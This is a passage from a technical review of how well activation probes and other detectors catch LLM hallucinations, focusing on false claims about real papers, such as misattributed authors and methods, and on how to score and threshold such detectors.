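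This fits the idea that internal signals detect missing facts better than misused ones, but a confabulation can also be a firmly held false belief. Under Kim and colleagues' standard instructions, 36% of errors were confabulations. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%, and the share in which the model expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. Most confabulations therefore probably concerned facts that the model could recognise it lacked.

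The remaining 4% are closer to the layer-normalisation claim, because the model gets them wrong however the question is asked, and its answers never express doubt. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of these errors on average, compared with 36% of semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues did not measure how familiar the subjects were, so we don't know how many of these errors concerned famous subjects.

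### Right answers hidden behind wrong ones

The best way to hold familiarity fixed is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, since both concern the same subject and relation. A score that tracked only the subject's familiarity would give both answers the same value. Gekhman and colleagues measured how often a model scores the right answer above a wrong one. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports their finding that a model can rank the right answer first and still fail to produce it, even after extensive sampling.

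This is the strongest evidence that a model can contain information about truth that familiarity does not explain. Using that information in a detector is harder, because the comparison requires the right answer to be among the candidates. A detector normally receives a single claim and has to flag it if its score is low enough. If scores also rise with the fame of the subject, a false claim about a famous paper may score higher than a true one about an obscure paper.

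In a separate paper with the same main title, *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave models with up to 14 billion parameters questions from a standard trivia set. When a model ranked a wrong word or name first, they looked for the right answer inside the network. In a substantial fraction of these failures, the first token of the right answer was already readable in the middle layers, where it scored above the answers to other questions of the same type.

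The right answer then ranked below another answer at the final layer. When Ruscio and Thompson raised its support there to the level typical of correct answers, it ranked first in most of the failures in most models. Most of the complete answers were still wrong, so getting the first token right was often not enough.

This test also requires knowing the right answer in advance. A detector without that requirement might check whether the middle layers favour a different answer from the one the model writes. It could catch the layer-normalisation error if the model has learned that Ba and colleagues introduced the method but names the more famous paper instead. It would miss the error if every layer favours the wrong paper.

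### Evidence from larger models

No one seems to have published a direct replication of Cheang and colleagues' experiment on larger models, or on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Cheang and colleagues note that outsiders can't do the internal analysis on commercial models because companies don't release the activations. Tests of these models' written answers can still show whether the same kind of error occurs.

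*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists and tested them separately on the two facts that decided the answer. One configuration of Claude, labelled "low", got both facts right for 76% of the questions but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These wrong choices made up 61% of all its errors, while complete ignorance explained at most 5.5%. Better knowledge alone would therefore not remove such errors, although the questions were designed to be confusing, so these shares don't describe ordinary use.

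That agrees with Calderon and colleagues' finding, also summarised in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, that frontier models are limited more by recalling facts than by storing them. If so, errors from missing knowledge should become rarer as models improve, and a larger share of errors should involve facts that the model has learned but fails to use. In the small models tested so far, detectors that read activations often did badly on these errors.

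Larger models also don't necessarily become more reliable as their subjects become better known. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured precision, the share of a model's statements that were correct, for entities at three levels of popularity. GPT-5.4's precision fell from 0.69 for the least popular group to 0.62 for the most popular, while its coverage of the known facts rose from 0.34 to 0.47. For DeepSeek V3.2, both measures rose with popularity. A detector that accepted all of GPT-5.4's statements about well-known entities would have accepted the group with the highest share of false statements.

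## Results for citations and long answers

Three studies have trained probes on references written from memory and long answers full of names and dates, where misattributed citations occur. On text like their training data, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.94. None of the studies reports a separate score for false claims about real papers, so how we should interpret these results depends on what each study counted as an error.

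### A probe for each field of a reference

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues took each reference that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had written, put a tag around every field, and ran the tagged text through the model again. The title came first, followed by the authors, venue, year and identifier. For each field, they trained a linear probe on the activations of all its tokens to predict whether the field was correct.

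| Field | AUROC at the best layer | Best layer, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.94 | 46 |
| Title | 0.89 | 64 |
| Identifier (DOI) | about 0.88 | 48 |
| Year | 0.83 | 2 |
| Venue | about 0.82 | 4 |

Chen and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92 on the fields they were trained on but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. The size of this drop depends on the model. On Mistral-Small-24B, probes also worked well on the fields they were trained on, and they transferred noticeably better to the others.

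The most important result here is that the probe trained on titles was almost useless for finding wrong authors. The title comes first in the tagged text, so there was nothing to compare it with, and the probe could only detect something about the title itself, such as whether the model recognised it. That makes this probe the closest thing in the study to a detector of invented papers.

The probes' success within fields may come partly from shortcuts. The year probe worked best at layer 2, where the model has done little processing, so it may partly have learned which years tend to be wrong. The author probe's AUROC was at least 0.89 at every layer, which suggests that simple clues such as the length of the list also helped it. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which asked models who wrote known papers, found that 34% of the names GPT-4o put first were wrong, compared with 76% of those it put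 tenth. A probe could therefore improve its score somewhat just by detecting a name's position in the list.

Famous papers may also have appeared in both the training and test data. Chen and colleagues put all references on a given topic in the same set, but their 50 topics include machine translation, efficient attention and vision transformers, and a model could reasonably cite *Attention Is All You Need* for all three.

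### Wrong authors on real papers

Chen and colleagues did not separate wrong author lists for real papers from author lists for invented papers. Their author label records only whether the list is correct, so Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio on the Transformer paper get the same label as Harlow and Venter on a paper that doesn't exist.

Their accuracy figures imply that at least about a third of the wrong author lists belonged to correct titles. Over all prompts, about 86% of the author lists were wrong, and at least 28% of references had a correct title with wrong authors.

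The AUROC for a mixed group of errors is the average of the AUROCs for its parts, weighted by their size. Suppose the author probe scored a perfect 1 whenever the title was also wrong, and that those cases made up two-thirds of the wrong lists. To reach 0.92 overall, it would need an AUROC of x on the remaining third, where

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × x = 0.92

which gives x = 0.76. If the probe was less than perfect on the wrong titles, or if correct titles made up more than a third, x would be higher. The estimate is rough because the probes scored tokens rather than whole references, which gives long lists more weight. Even so, the author probe probably detected many wrong lists on real papers.

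However, most of those lists were probably unlike the Bahdanau example. Topaz and colleagues found that models often give a real paper the right first author and made-up coauthors. Models also add names to short lists. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, they gave an average of 2.5 names for single-author papers, and 2.3 of those names were wrong. A familiarity signal could flag invented coauthors without detecting that a paper had been credited to the wrong people.

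Chen and colleagues have most of the data needed to test this. They labelled titles and authors separately and recorded where each author's name begins and ends. They could score wrong author lists only where the title is correct, then group those lists by whether the wrong names belong to real researchers in the field. Lists containing only real but wrong names would be the closest match to the Bahdanau sentence.

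### Turning neurons up and down

A probe shows that activations differ between right and wrong references, but the difference may not affect what the model writes. To test whether it does, Chen and colleagues looked for individual neurons associated with errors and changed their activations while the model wrote new references.

They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output:

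contribution = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

where a is the neuron's activation, w is the list of weights that carries it into the output, and y is the output itself. The model has about 1.77 million such neurons. For each field, they trained a classifier that gives most neurons a weight of zero, and repeated this on 20 random halves of the data. They kept the neurons that more than 60% of the runs selected and whose activity went with errors. With shuffled labels, no neuron passed this test.

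They then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by 4 or by 0. The table gives the percentage of correct entries in the field whose neurons they changed:

| Field | Neurons selected | Unchanged model | Multiplied by 4 | Switched off | Random neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3 | 4.7 | 82.8 | 59.9 |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5 | 8.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 |
| Year | 129 | 48.5 | 27.7 | 46.5 | 40.8 |
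| Venue | 51 | 41.2 | 31.6 | 35.1 | 35.2 |
| Identifier | 30 | 54.6 | 38.1 | 55.2 | 49.1 |

Amplifying the neurons reduced accuracy in every field (p = 0.031, the lowest value this test can give with five fields). The evidence that switching them off improves accuracy is much weaker. Compared with the unchanged model, only titles and authors gained more than a point, and years and venues got worse, although Chen and colleagues write that performance improves across fields. Switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones in four of the five fields (p = 0.062), but this is a weak baseline because switching off random neurons made results worse in every field.

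The gains for titles and authors are also small given how few references were tested. Each condition covered two citation styles, ten topics and five references per prompt, or at most 100 references, so a gain of six points is about six references. The standard error of each percentage is about 4 to 5 points. The gain for authors may not be specific to the author neurons, because author accuracy also reached 23.7% when Chen and colleagues multiplied the identifier neurons by 4, and 23.2% when they switched off the year neurons.

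Making references worse appears to be easier than making them better. Amplifying the title neurons left the model with no correct author lists, which makes sense because an invented title has no correct authors. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. Probes detected errors better than chance in the models with more than a billion parameters, but pushing activations along the probe's direction did not produce factual answers in any of the seven.

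### A truthfulness probe that failed on citations

Naboulsi tested whether a probe trained on general true and false statements can also detect fabricated citations. The test used a compressed copy of Tülu-3-8B, an openly available assistant built on Llama 3.1 8B, because the full version did not fit on the graphics card.

The probe learned from 4,026 statements, half true and half false, based on two sets of general-knowledge and science questions. It used each statement's activations, averaged over all tokens. Naboulsi chose layer 14 because the probe did best there on 502 held-out statements, with an AUROC of 0.947. The citations came from the model's own answers; 2,363 were fabricated and 2,224 were real.

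On those citations, the probe's AUROC was 0.434. That is within the range of 20 probes trained on shuffled labels (0.398 to 0.625), so it isn't reliable evidence that the probe ranked the citations backwards. The highest AUROC at any other layer was 0.528. Naboulsi then trained a new probe on half of the citations. It had an AUROC of 0.886 on the other half, which came from different questions.

Naboulsi had committed in advance to treating a near-chance result as a failure to transfer. The second probe supports that interpretation because it detected a usable signal in the same layer. The format of the text may explain much of the failure, since a reference is mostly a list of names and numbers rather than a statement that is true or false by itself, such as "Paris is the capital of France."

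Naboulsi does not report the reverse test, which would apply the citation probe to true and false statements. That test would be more useful here, because if the probe could tell them apart, that would suggest it had learned more than whether a cited work exists.

### What the difficulty control leaves open

As explained earlier, a probe may have learned only which questions are hard. Naboulsi had planned a control for this and used the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, to estimate difficulty. This model had answered each question four times, once under each prompt. If k of those answers contained any citation, real or fabricated, the score for the question was

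d = log((k + ½) / 5)

A low score is meant to indicate a hard question. Naboulsi trained another model to predict d from Tülu's activations and used its predictions to detect fabricated citations:

| Detector | AUROC, all test citations | AUROC, questions about obscure or invented works |
|---|---|---|
| Citation probe | 0.886 | 0.895 |
| Difficulty predicted from activations | 0.522 | 0.530 |
| Difficulty score alone | 0.504 | 0.572 |

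Difficulty, measured this way, can't explain the probe's success. But the measure is crude because it has only five possible values, and most questions must have scored near the bottom, since the base model included a citation in just 21% of its answers. Naboulsi also discloses writing the code for this control after seeing the result of 0.886.

More importantly, the control doesn't measure how familiar the cited work is. All citations in answers to the same question get the same d, whether they name a famous paper or an invented one. The real works that models cite from memory are usually famous, so a probe that detected only familiarity could easily pass this control. The activations also came from the original prompts, so the probe could detect whether a prompt asked for citations, a request that greatly increases fabrication. Testing the probe separately under each prompt would rule that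 out.

Another problem is that Naboulsi's labels recorded only whether a cited paper exists. A third of the questions asked about works that don't exist. If the model answered one of them by citing a real paper, the citation was labeled "real" even though the paper couldn't support a claim about the invented work. The probe's examples of correct citations may therefore have included misattributed ones, but Naboulsi doesn't report how many. Training on such labels would teach a probe to give real papers low suspicion scores even when they are cited for the wrong claim.

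Naboulsi concludes only that the activations contain a signal that is associated with fabrication and isn't explained by this measure of difficulty. Naboulsi declines to conclude that the model knows or represents that a citation is fake. Naboulsi did not run the planned main test on a model with 70 billion parameters, or test whether changing the signal would change what the model writes.

### Names and dates in long answers

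Obeso and colleagues tested larger models and longer answers. They trained probes to score each token as the model writes it. The training data was about 25,000 answers from five models, with labels for names, dates, citations and other short stretches of text. The linear probes read the activations about 95% of the way through the network.

They also trained adapted probes, which add small trainable changes to the language model's own weights. For semantic entropy, they cut the answer off just before each name or date, sampled ten continuations and measured how much their meanings differed. The AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B were:

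| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Adapted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

At a false positive rate of 10% on the long factual answers, the linear probe caught 65% of the errors, the adapted probe 72% and semantic entropy 39%. Semantic entropy may do worse here partly because a long answer can continue correctly in several ways. After "She worked with", for example, different continuations can correctly name different colleagues.

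Adapted probes change the model they monitor, which can make it less accurate. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, one version reduced accuracy on a broad knowledge test from 71% to 63%. Obeso and colleagues largely avoided this by penalising changes to the model's output during training, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89 on that model.

Obeso and colleagues also used an adapted probe to stop Llama-3.3-70B when the probe's score passed a threshold. On a set of difficult factual questions, the share answered wrongly fell from about 55% to 9%, but the share answered correctly also fell, from 21% to 10%. They consider the probes too unreliable for practical use.

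Adapted probes worked almost as well on text written by other models, usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on their own model's text. Obeso and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes detect general features of factual accuracy. Familiarity with names could also explain it. Models trained on similar text should have been exposed to many of the same names, so a name that one model invented would probably be unfamiliar to another.

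### False relations between real things

The main limitation, which Obeso and colleagues acknowledge, is that many factual errors are relational, meaning they falsely connect real entities. The layer-normalisation sentence is an error of this kind. Their labelling model sometimes marked a whole phrase for such an error, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy is real, but the person may not have been elected to it in that year, or at all. These long phrases were a minority, since half of the marked stretches had five tokens or fewer.

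But their test sets must contain false claims about real entities. A wrong date is usually a false claim about a real person or event, and wrong trivia answers also tend to name something real. Dates were among the most common items they labelled, and their probes worked about equally well on dates, people and organisations. This is some evidence that the probes detect more than invented names.

This result is weaker evidence about familiar subjects, because a wrong date may belong to an obscure person, whose name alone could raise the score. The trivia test included only questions that the model got right all five times or wrong all five times. This makes the two groups easier to separate, so even a signal that detected only whether a question was hard for the model would do well.

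The mathematics result is clearer evidence that the probes detect errors other than invented names. Their training data contained no mathematics, and errors on these problems usually involve no invented entity. Obeso and colleagues took the highest token score in each solution and tested whether it predicted a wrong final answer. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.86.

Part of that may come from length, because a longer solution has more chances to contain a high-scoring token and harder problems tend to need longer solutions. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable each token was, reached 0.78 scored the same way. In the smaller Llama, semantic entropy scored 0.85 on mathematics, slightly better than the linear probe. Even if the probe does detect faulty reasoning, good performance on mathematics doesn't establish that it would catch the layer-normalisation error, because a slip in algebra is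 very different from a strong association between a famous paper and the wrong method.

*Halluverse-M^3* (2026) tested how well models find different kinds of errors in text, and wrong relations were harder to find than wrong entities in every language and task. But the test relied on models' written judgements, so it doesn't settle what their activations contain. Some later work on probes has still focused on the easier errors. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the linear probe with a small neural network but targets fabricated names, dates and citations.

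### The three studies side by side

| Study and model | Errors counted as wrong | Training labels | Where the probe reads | AUROC | Were misattributed claims tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Wrong fields in real and invented references | Correct or wrong, for each field | Every token of the field | 0.81–0.92 on the same field, 0.46–0.59 on others | No claims; wrong authors on real papers included but not scored separately |
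| Naboulsi, Tülu-3-8B, truthfulness probe | Fabricated citations, including real titles with another paper's authors | True or false general statements | Average over the citation | 0.434 | No |
| Naboulsi, Tülu-3-8B, citation probe | Same | Fabricated or real citations | Average over the citation | 0.886 | No; some may be labelled "real" |
| Obeso and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B | Invented names, and wrong facts about real entities | Supported or unsupported, for each name, date or phrase | Highest-scoring token | 0.87 linear, 0.90 adapted, on long factual answers | Some included, but not scored separately |

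### The test that is still missing

Eight searches of arXiv, where most research on language models first appears, found no study that uses activations to detect unsupported claims about real papers, legal cases or quotations. The searches did not cover journals, forums or the wider web, so such a study may exist elsewhere. Several 2026 papers come close, but each lacks some part of such a test.

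*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) presents a legal benchmark that includes false claims about real court cases. A language model creates them by rewriting accurate statements of what a court decided so that they misrepresent the case, while leaving the case and its citation unchanged. It might remove a limitation to make a rule seem broader, or attribute a claim to the Fourteenth Amendment instead of the Fourth. However, these errors are planted, rather than mistakes a model made on its own.

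*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) uses a separate checker, rather than the writing model's activations, to find unsupported claims in the model's own writing. The checker compares the claims with the cited text. In one example, a model wrote that a training method may need further alignment to work well. The cited passage only compared that method with document retrieval, so the checker flagged the citation.

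*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traces the attention heads and layers involved in citing a document supplied in the prompt, to study whether the model really used the document. A model might recall a fact about drug interactions from training and then cite a document that happens to confirm it. The document would support the claim, but the citation would misrepresent where the answer came from. A signal that detects this problem wouldn't necessarily show whether the claim is true.

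Starting with Obeso and colleagues' data would be quicker, because they have released their labelled answers. Their prompts include 500 about landmark court cases and 500 about notable people, so many of the errors should concern familiar subjects. A researcher could divide those errors into invented names and false claims about real entities, check which subjects the model knows, and score the existing probes on each group.

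## Scoring the comparison and setting a threshold

The usual single AUROC for all errors together is close to useless for this comparison, because it depends on how many errors of each kind the researcher happened to include.

### One score for two kinds of error

Because AUROC compares pairs of wrong and correct items, every wrong item counts equally as long as all of them meet the same correct items. The pooled AUROC is then a weighted average:

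pooled AUROC = s × (AUROC on invented papers) + (1 − s) × (AUROC on misattributed content)

where s is the share of the errors that are invented papers.

As an illustration, a detector might have an AUROC of 0.93 on invented papers and 0.69 on false claims about real ones. These values come from the last-token probes that Cheang and colleagues tested on unassociated and associated errors about people. The same detector's pooled AUROC would be 0.89 if 84% of the errors were invented papers, but 0.74 if 20% were. The 84% is realistic because it was the unassociated share of Llama's errors in that study. A test with that mix would make the detector look successful despite its weaker performance on real papers.

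The mix can also determine which of two detectors scores higher. Suppose a rival scores 0.85 on invented papers and 0.80 on misattributed content. It loses 0.84 to 0.89 on the first mix but wins 0.81 to 0.74 on the second. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) found a similar reversal among tools that check references. A different tool came first when the paper stopped counting real works with wrong details as hallucinations.

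The formula applies only when one detector scores both kinds of error against the same correct items. Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, so 0.89 is an illustration, not a result they measured. Using different correct items for each kind distorts the pooled figure more, and can even raise it above each of the figures it combines, as happened with the ReDeEP detector. Reporting the two AUROCs separately avoids this problem and lets anyone who needs a pooled figure compute it for their own mix of errors.

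### From AUROC to errors caught

An AUROC of 0.69 may sound respectable. What it means in practice depends on the threshold, and a simple assumption gives a first estimate. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong items follow two bell curves of the same width, whose centres lie d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

recall = Φ(d − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the height of the threshold above the centre of the correct items. A false positive rate of 10% puts z at 1.28. An AUROC of 0.93 then gives a d of 2.09 and a recall of 79%. An AUROC of 0.69 gives a d of 0.70 and a recall of only 28%.

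In medical journals, 80 of every 1,000 references contain a major quotation error. Nearly all of these errors concern real papers, so the relevant figure is 0.69 rather than the 0.93 for invented papers. The detector would catch 22 of the 80 errors, while a buyer who had seen it tested only on invented papers would expect it to catch 63. In both cases it would also flag 92 of the 920 correct references. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, would therefore be about 20% instead of the expected 41%.

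In general, with a base rate b and a false positive rate f,

precision = b × recall / (b × recall + (1 − b) × f)

The result depends heavily on which published base rate is used. Baethge and Jergas give a prediction interval of 2% to 26% for major errors, and a rate of 10.5% in the studies where they did not have to estimate the number of quotations. For model-written text, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* found that GPT-4o gave a wrong author list for 21 of the 141 real papers (14.9%) it cited in mental health reviews.

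| Errors per 1,000 references | False alarms | Caught at 0.93 | Precision at 0.93 | Caught at 0.69 | Precision at 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98 | 16 | 14% | 6 | 5% |
| 80 | 92 | 63 | 41% | 22 | 20% |
| 105 | 90 | 83 | 48% | 29 | 25% |
| 149 | 85 | 118 | 58% | 42 | 33% |
| 260 | 74 | 205 | 74% | 73 | 50% |

Precision covers only flagged references, but users also draw conclusions from unflagged ones, where the weaker signal helps even less. With 80 errors per 1,000 references, an unflagged reference has a 2.0% chance of being wrong at an AUROC of 0.93. At 0.69, the chance is 6.5%, only slightly below the 8% base rate. Lowering the threshold enough to catch 80% of the errors at 0.69 would also flag 56% of the correct references, and it would then be simpler to check every reference.

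Obeso and colleagues report both AUROC and recall at a 10% false positive rate, so we can test the bell-curve assumption against their results. For the adapted probe on long factual answers from the larger Llama, the formula correctly predicts the observed recall of 72%. For perplexity on the same answers, the AUROC is 0.706 and the formula correctly predicts a recall of 30%. But for perplexity on mathematics problems with the smaller Llama, the AUROC is 0.714 and the formula predicts a recall of 32%, while the observed recall was 16%.

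The assumption may also understate the gap between the two kinds of error. At a threshold with an 11% false positive rate, Cheang and colleagues' probe caught 88% of unassociated errors, compared with the 81% predicted by the formula. The formula was about right for associated errors. It is therefore best used only for papers that report just an AUROC, and anyone running a new test should report the recall they measured.

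### One threshold for both kinds

Invented and misattributed references need the same threshold, because people using a detector don't know in advance which kind a suspicious reference is. They couldn't apply a separate threshold to each. Both kinds also need to be scored by the same detector, because separately trained probes can have different false positive rates at the same threshold. At the same threshold, Cheang and colleagues' probe for associated errors wrongly flagged about four times as many correct answers as their probe for unassociated errors. With one detector and one shared set of correct items, the false positive rate is the same for both kinds, so the comparison only requires the recall for each.

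The researcher should set the threshold using correct claims that are not in the final test, for example at the score that only 10% of them exceed. With 200 such claims, the actual false positive rate will usually be within about four percentage points of 10%.

The claims used to set the threshold have to include true statements about obscure papers, in roughly the proportion that users will meet. If a detector flags 10% of true claims about famous papers and 60% of true claims about obscure ones, its false positive rate is 35% on a reference list split evenly between the two. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger saw a similar effect when they asked models to judge references from memory. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41% of real papers from their main set, nearly all published between 2021 and 2023, and 76% of real papers from 2024 and 2025, which it was less likely to have encountered in training.

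Thresholds also need rechecking. In the same study, changing only the prompt's wording moved a model's false positive rate by 10 to 37 points. Claude Opus 4.7, accessed through the same outside service both times, wrongly flagged 7% of real references in May 2026 and 15% in September. A probe's scores wouldn't change over time on a model with fixed weights, but a new system prompt could shift them.

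### Deciding beforehand what "as well as" means

A signal might score 0.93 on invented papers and 0.90 on misattributed content, a shortfall of 0.03. To test whether it catches both equally well, the researcher has to choose a margin beforehand, meaning the largest shortfall that would still count as equal. The researcher can claim equality only if the whole confidence interval for the shortfall lies below that margin. The lack of a significant difference isn't enough, because a small enough study will fail to find one between almost any two scores.

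Near the top of the AUROC scale, a small drop can mean a large loss of recall. Under the bell-curve assumption, a drop from 0.93 to 0.88 cuts recall at a 10% false positive rate from 79% to 65%. Limiting the loss to ten points of recall requires an AUROC margin of about 0.03.

The confidence interval has to treat each family of linked items as a single unit, which means resampling whole families:

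1. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original test.
2. Keep all the items in each drawn family and compute the two AUROCs and their difference.
3. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the differences.

Before collecting anything, a researcher can estimate how many items this will take. A standard approximation for the error of an AUROC of A, with m wrong and n correct items, is

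SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(A/(2 − A) − A²) + (n − 1)(2A²/(1 + A) − A²)] / (mn)

With 200 items of each kind, the standard error is about 0.026 at an AUROC of 0.69 and 0.013 at 0.93. These figures are close to the standard deviations across random splits in Cheang and colleagues' tests of the same size, which were 0.03 and 0.01.

If the two AUROCs were independent, their difference of 0.24 would have a standard error of about 0.030, so the gap is eight times as large as its error. Two hundred items are plenty for finding a gap of that size. Showing that there is no gap takes more. For a 95% interval to fall below the margin in 80% of tests when the two kinds are truly equal, the standard error of the difference can be at most

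margin / (1.96 + 0.84)

For a margin of 0.05, that is 0.018. Because the squared error shrinks in proportion to the number of items, the required numbers follow directly:

| True AUROC on both kinds | Items per class, margin 0.05 | Items per class, margin 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 225 | 620 |
| 0.80 | 615 | 1,710 |
| 0.69 | 870 | 2,410 |

These numbers are slightly too high because the two AUROCs share their correct items, which makes the estimate of their difference more precise. However, correlation between claims in the same family raises the number needed. If each family supplies three false claims whose scores correlate at 0.3, the requirement grows by a factor of about 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3, or 1.6, from 225 claims to 360, drawn from 120 families.

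Planting 225 false claims is easy, but finding that many natural errors is slow. If a model misdescribes famous papers 8% of the time, it requires checking about 2,800 claims against their sources.

### What each result would justify

The same two AUROCs can support different conclusions, depending on the training data and the origin of the errors.

| Invented papers | Misattributed content | Condition | Conclusion |
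|---|---|---|---|
| High | Near 0.5 | Probe trained on invented papers only | This probe detects unfamiliar names; one trained on misattributed content might still work |
| High | Near 0.5 | A probe trained on misattributed content fails too | Linear probes at this layer and token don't find such errors |
| High | About 0.7 | Any training | Scores can set the order of checking, but a low score clears nothing |
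| High | Within the margin | Probe trained on invented papers only | Strong evidence that the two kinds of error share a signal |
| High | Within the margin | Only after training on both | The activations register both kinds, possibly in different ways; other kinds of misattribution need their own test |
| High | High for planted errors, near 0.5 for natural ones | Any training | The signal responds to claims the model would not have made, and is no use on its own mistakes |
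| High | Interval covers both no gap and a large one | Any training | No conclusion; the test needs more families |
| Low | Low | Any training | Probably a fault in the set-up, since other studies separated invented names from famous ones almost perfectly |

An AUROC described as "near 0.5" also needs a confidence interval. With 200 items of each kind, an observed AUROC of 0.50 rules out true values above about 0.56, but with only 20 of each it rules out very little.

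A researcher who reports a high score on invented papers should also run a text-only classifier on the same references, because the activations may add almost nothing beyond the wording. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) describes a classifier by Naser that uses 27 features of a reference's wording and no activations. It separated references that an audit had confirmed from unconfirmed ones with an AUROC of 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on references from models left out of its training. Naboulsi's citation probe reached 0.886 on different data.

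### Stopping the answer

The most drastic use of a threshold is to make the model decline. Obeso and colleagues' experiment with an adapted probe, mentioned earlier, gives an idea of the cost. It used SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and replaced an answer with a statement such as "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5. Llama-3.3-70B then attempted 19.1% of the questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. In counts per 1,000 questions:

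| | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe blocked 83% of the wrong answers and 55% of the right ones, and half of the remaining answers were wrong. In the other four models, it blocked between 46% and 71% of the right answers.

Stopping 83% of wrong answers and 55% of right ones corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.72 under the bell-curve formula. The same type of probe reached 0.98 on trivia, probably in part because the trivia test excluded questions the model answered inconsistently. Many right answers on SimpleQA may also concern little-known subjects, which a familiarity signal would flag, though the experiment didn't test this.

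Whether the trade is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. On these questions the probe prevented 454 wrong answers but also blocked 116 right ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. If a probe with the same two rates monitored 1,000 claims about papers, 80 of them wrong, it would prevent 66 wrong claims and remove 503 right ones. A wrong claim would then have to do nearly eight times as much harm as a right one does good. Refusal suits questions that the model mostly gets wrong. Where most claims are right, it makes more sense for a flag to trigger a check, because a false alarm then takes a few seconds of computing or a few minutes of reading and the user keeps the answer.

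### Choosing what to check against the source

Every reference should go through a database lookup regardless of its internal score, because lookups take few resources and already detect invented papers well. In its own tests on physics references, *CiteCheck* achieved an F1 of 98.3% on wholly fabricated references and 81.7% on real papers with altered details. Lookups can also repair references. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, adding a lookup raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%.

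The weak point of these tools is false alarms. Across the 13 independent tools in *HALLMARK*, the false positive rate ranged from 4% to 70%. If 2% of references are fabricated, only about 16% of even the best tool's flags are correct. *Hallucination Detector* tests its checker only on 100 known fabrications, so it can measure recall but not precision.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a database lookup tool caught 99% of the faulty references but wrongly flagged 43% of the real ones, largely because models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger also caught 99%, with a false positive rate of only 4%, by running a rule-based checker first and passing only the unresolved references to the model. They treat this result as an upper bound on performance because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark.

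None of these tools checks whether the paper supports the claim. An internal signal could help decide which claims get that slower check. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims are wrong and there is time to check 200. Checking 200 at random would find about 16 errors. If the AUROC on misattributed content is 0.69, checking the 200 claims with the highest scores would find about 33, which is twice as many but still less than half of the errors.

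So the score shouldn't be the only reason to put a claim on the list. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), which proposes a procedure for examiners of computing dissertations, gives priority to citations that support the central claims. The same rule works for model output, and it adds famous papers that a familiarity signal would miss. The list should also include a random sample of unflagged claims, because without one nobody can tell how many errors the signal misses.

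Software can do much of this checking. According to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026), Wu and colleagues automated it in 2025 and found that, for seven models, 50% to 90% of responses lacked full support from the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

Automated verdicts on support are much less reliable than lookups, though. *Peerify* (2026) gave models the text of a paper and a reviewer's claim about it, and asked whether the paper supported the claim, partly supported it, contradicted it or left it open. On the sets of claims that could be decided from the paper's text, the best configurations reached an average F1 of only 0.45 to 0.50 across the labels. The models included small, inexpensive ones such as GPT-5-mini, and reviewers' claims are often about what a paper lacks, which is harder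 to verify than an ordinary citation. Even so, verdicts from a checker at that level can't be treated as final.

*BibAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by using a reasoning model only on hard cases. The system selects the ten paragraphs of the source most similar to the claim and narrows them to three. A small model then estimates whether any short passage in those three supports or contradicts the claim. If its confidence is above 90%, the process ends there. Otherwise the reasoning model judges the claim several times, and if fewer than 60% of its verdicts agree, the system labels the claim undecidable and shows the passages to a person. Li and colleagues report that this method finds more faulty citations than giving a language model the full text, with much less computation.

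The layer-normalisation claim would be a hard case for any such system because the Transformer paper mentions layer normalisation, so the checker has to distinguish using a method from introducing it. To stop models from answering from memory, Li and colleagues limited their benchmark to papers about which a panel of strong models could answer none of ten detailed questions. Because every source is unfamiliar, the results can't show whether a checker that already associates a famous paper with the wrong method will read the passage correctly.

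For sources behind a paywall, the system collects what later papers say about the source and uses those accounts as votes on the claim. This should work when one author has made an isolated mistake. If many authors have copied the same misquotation from one another, the vote would support the error.
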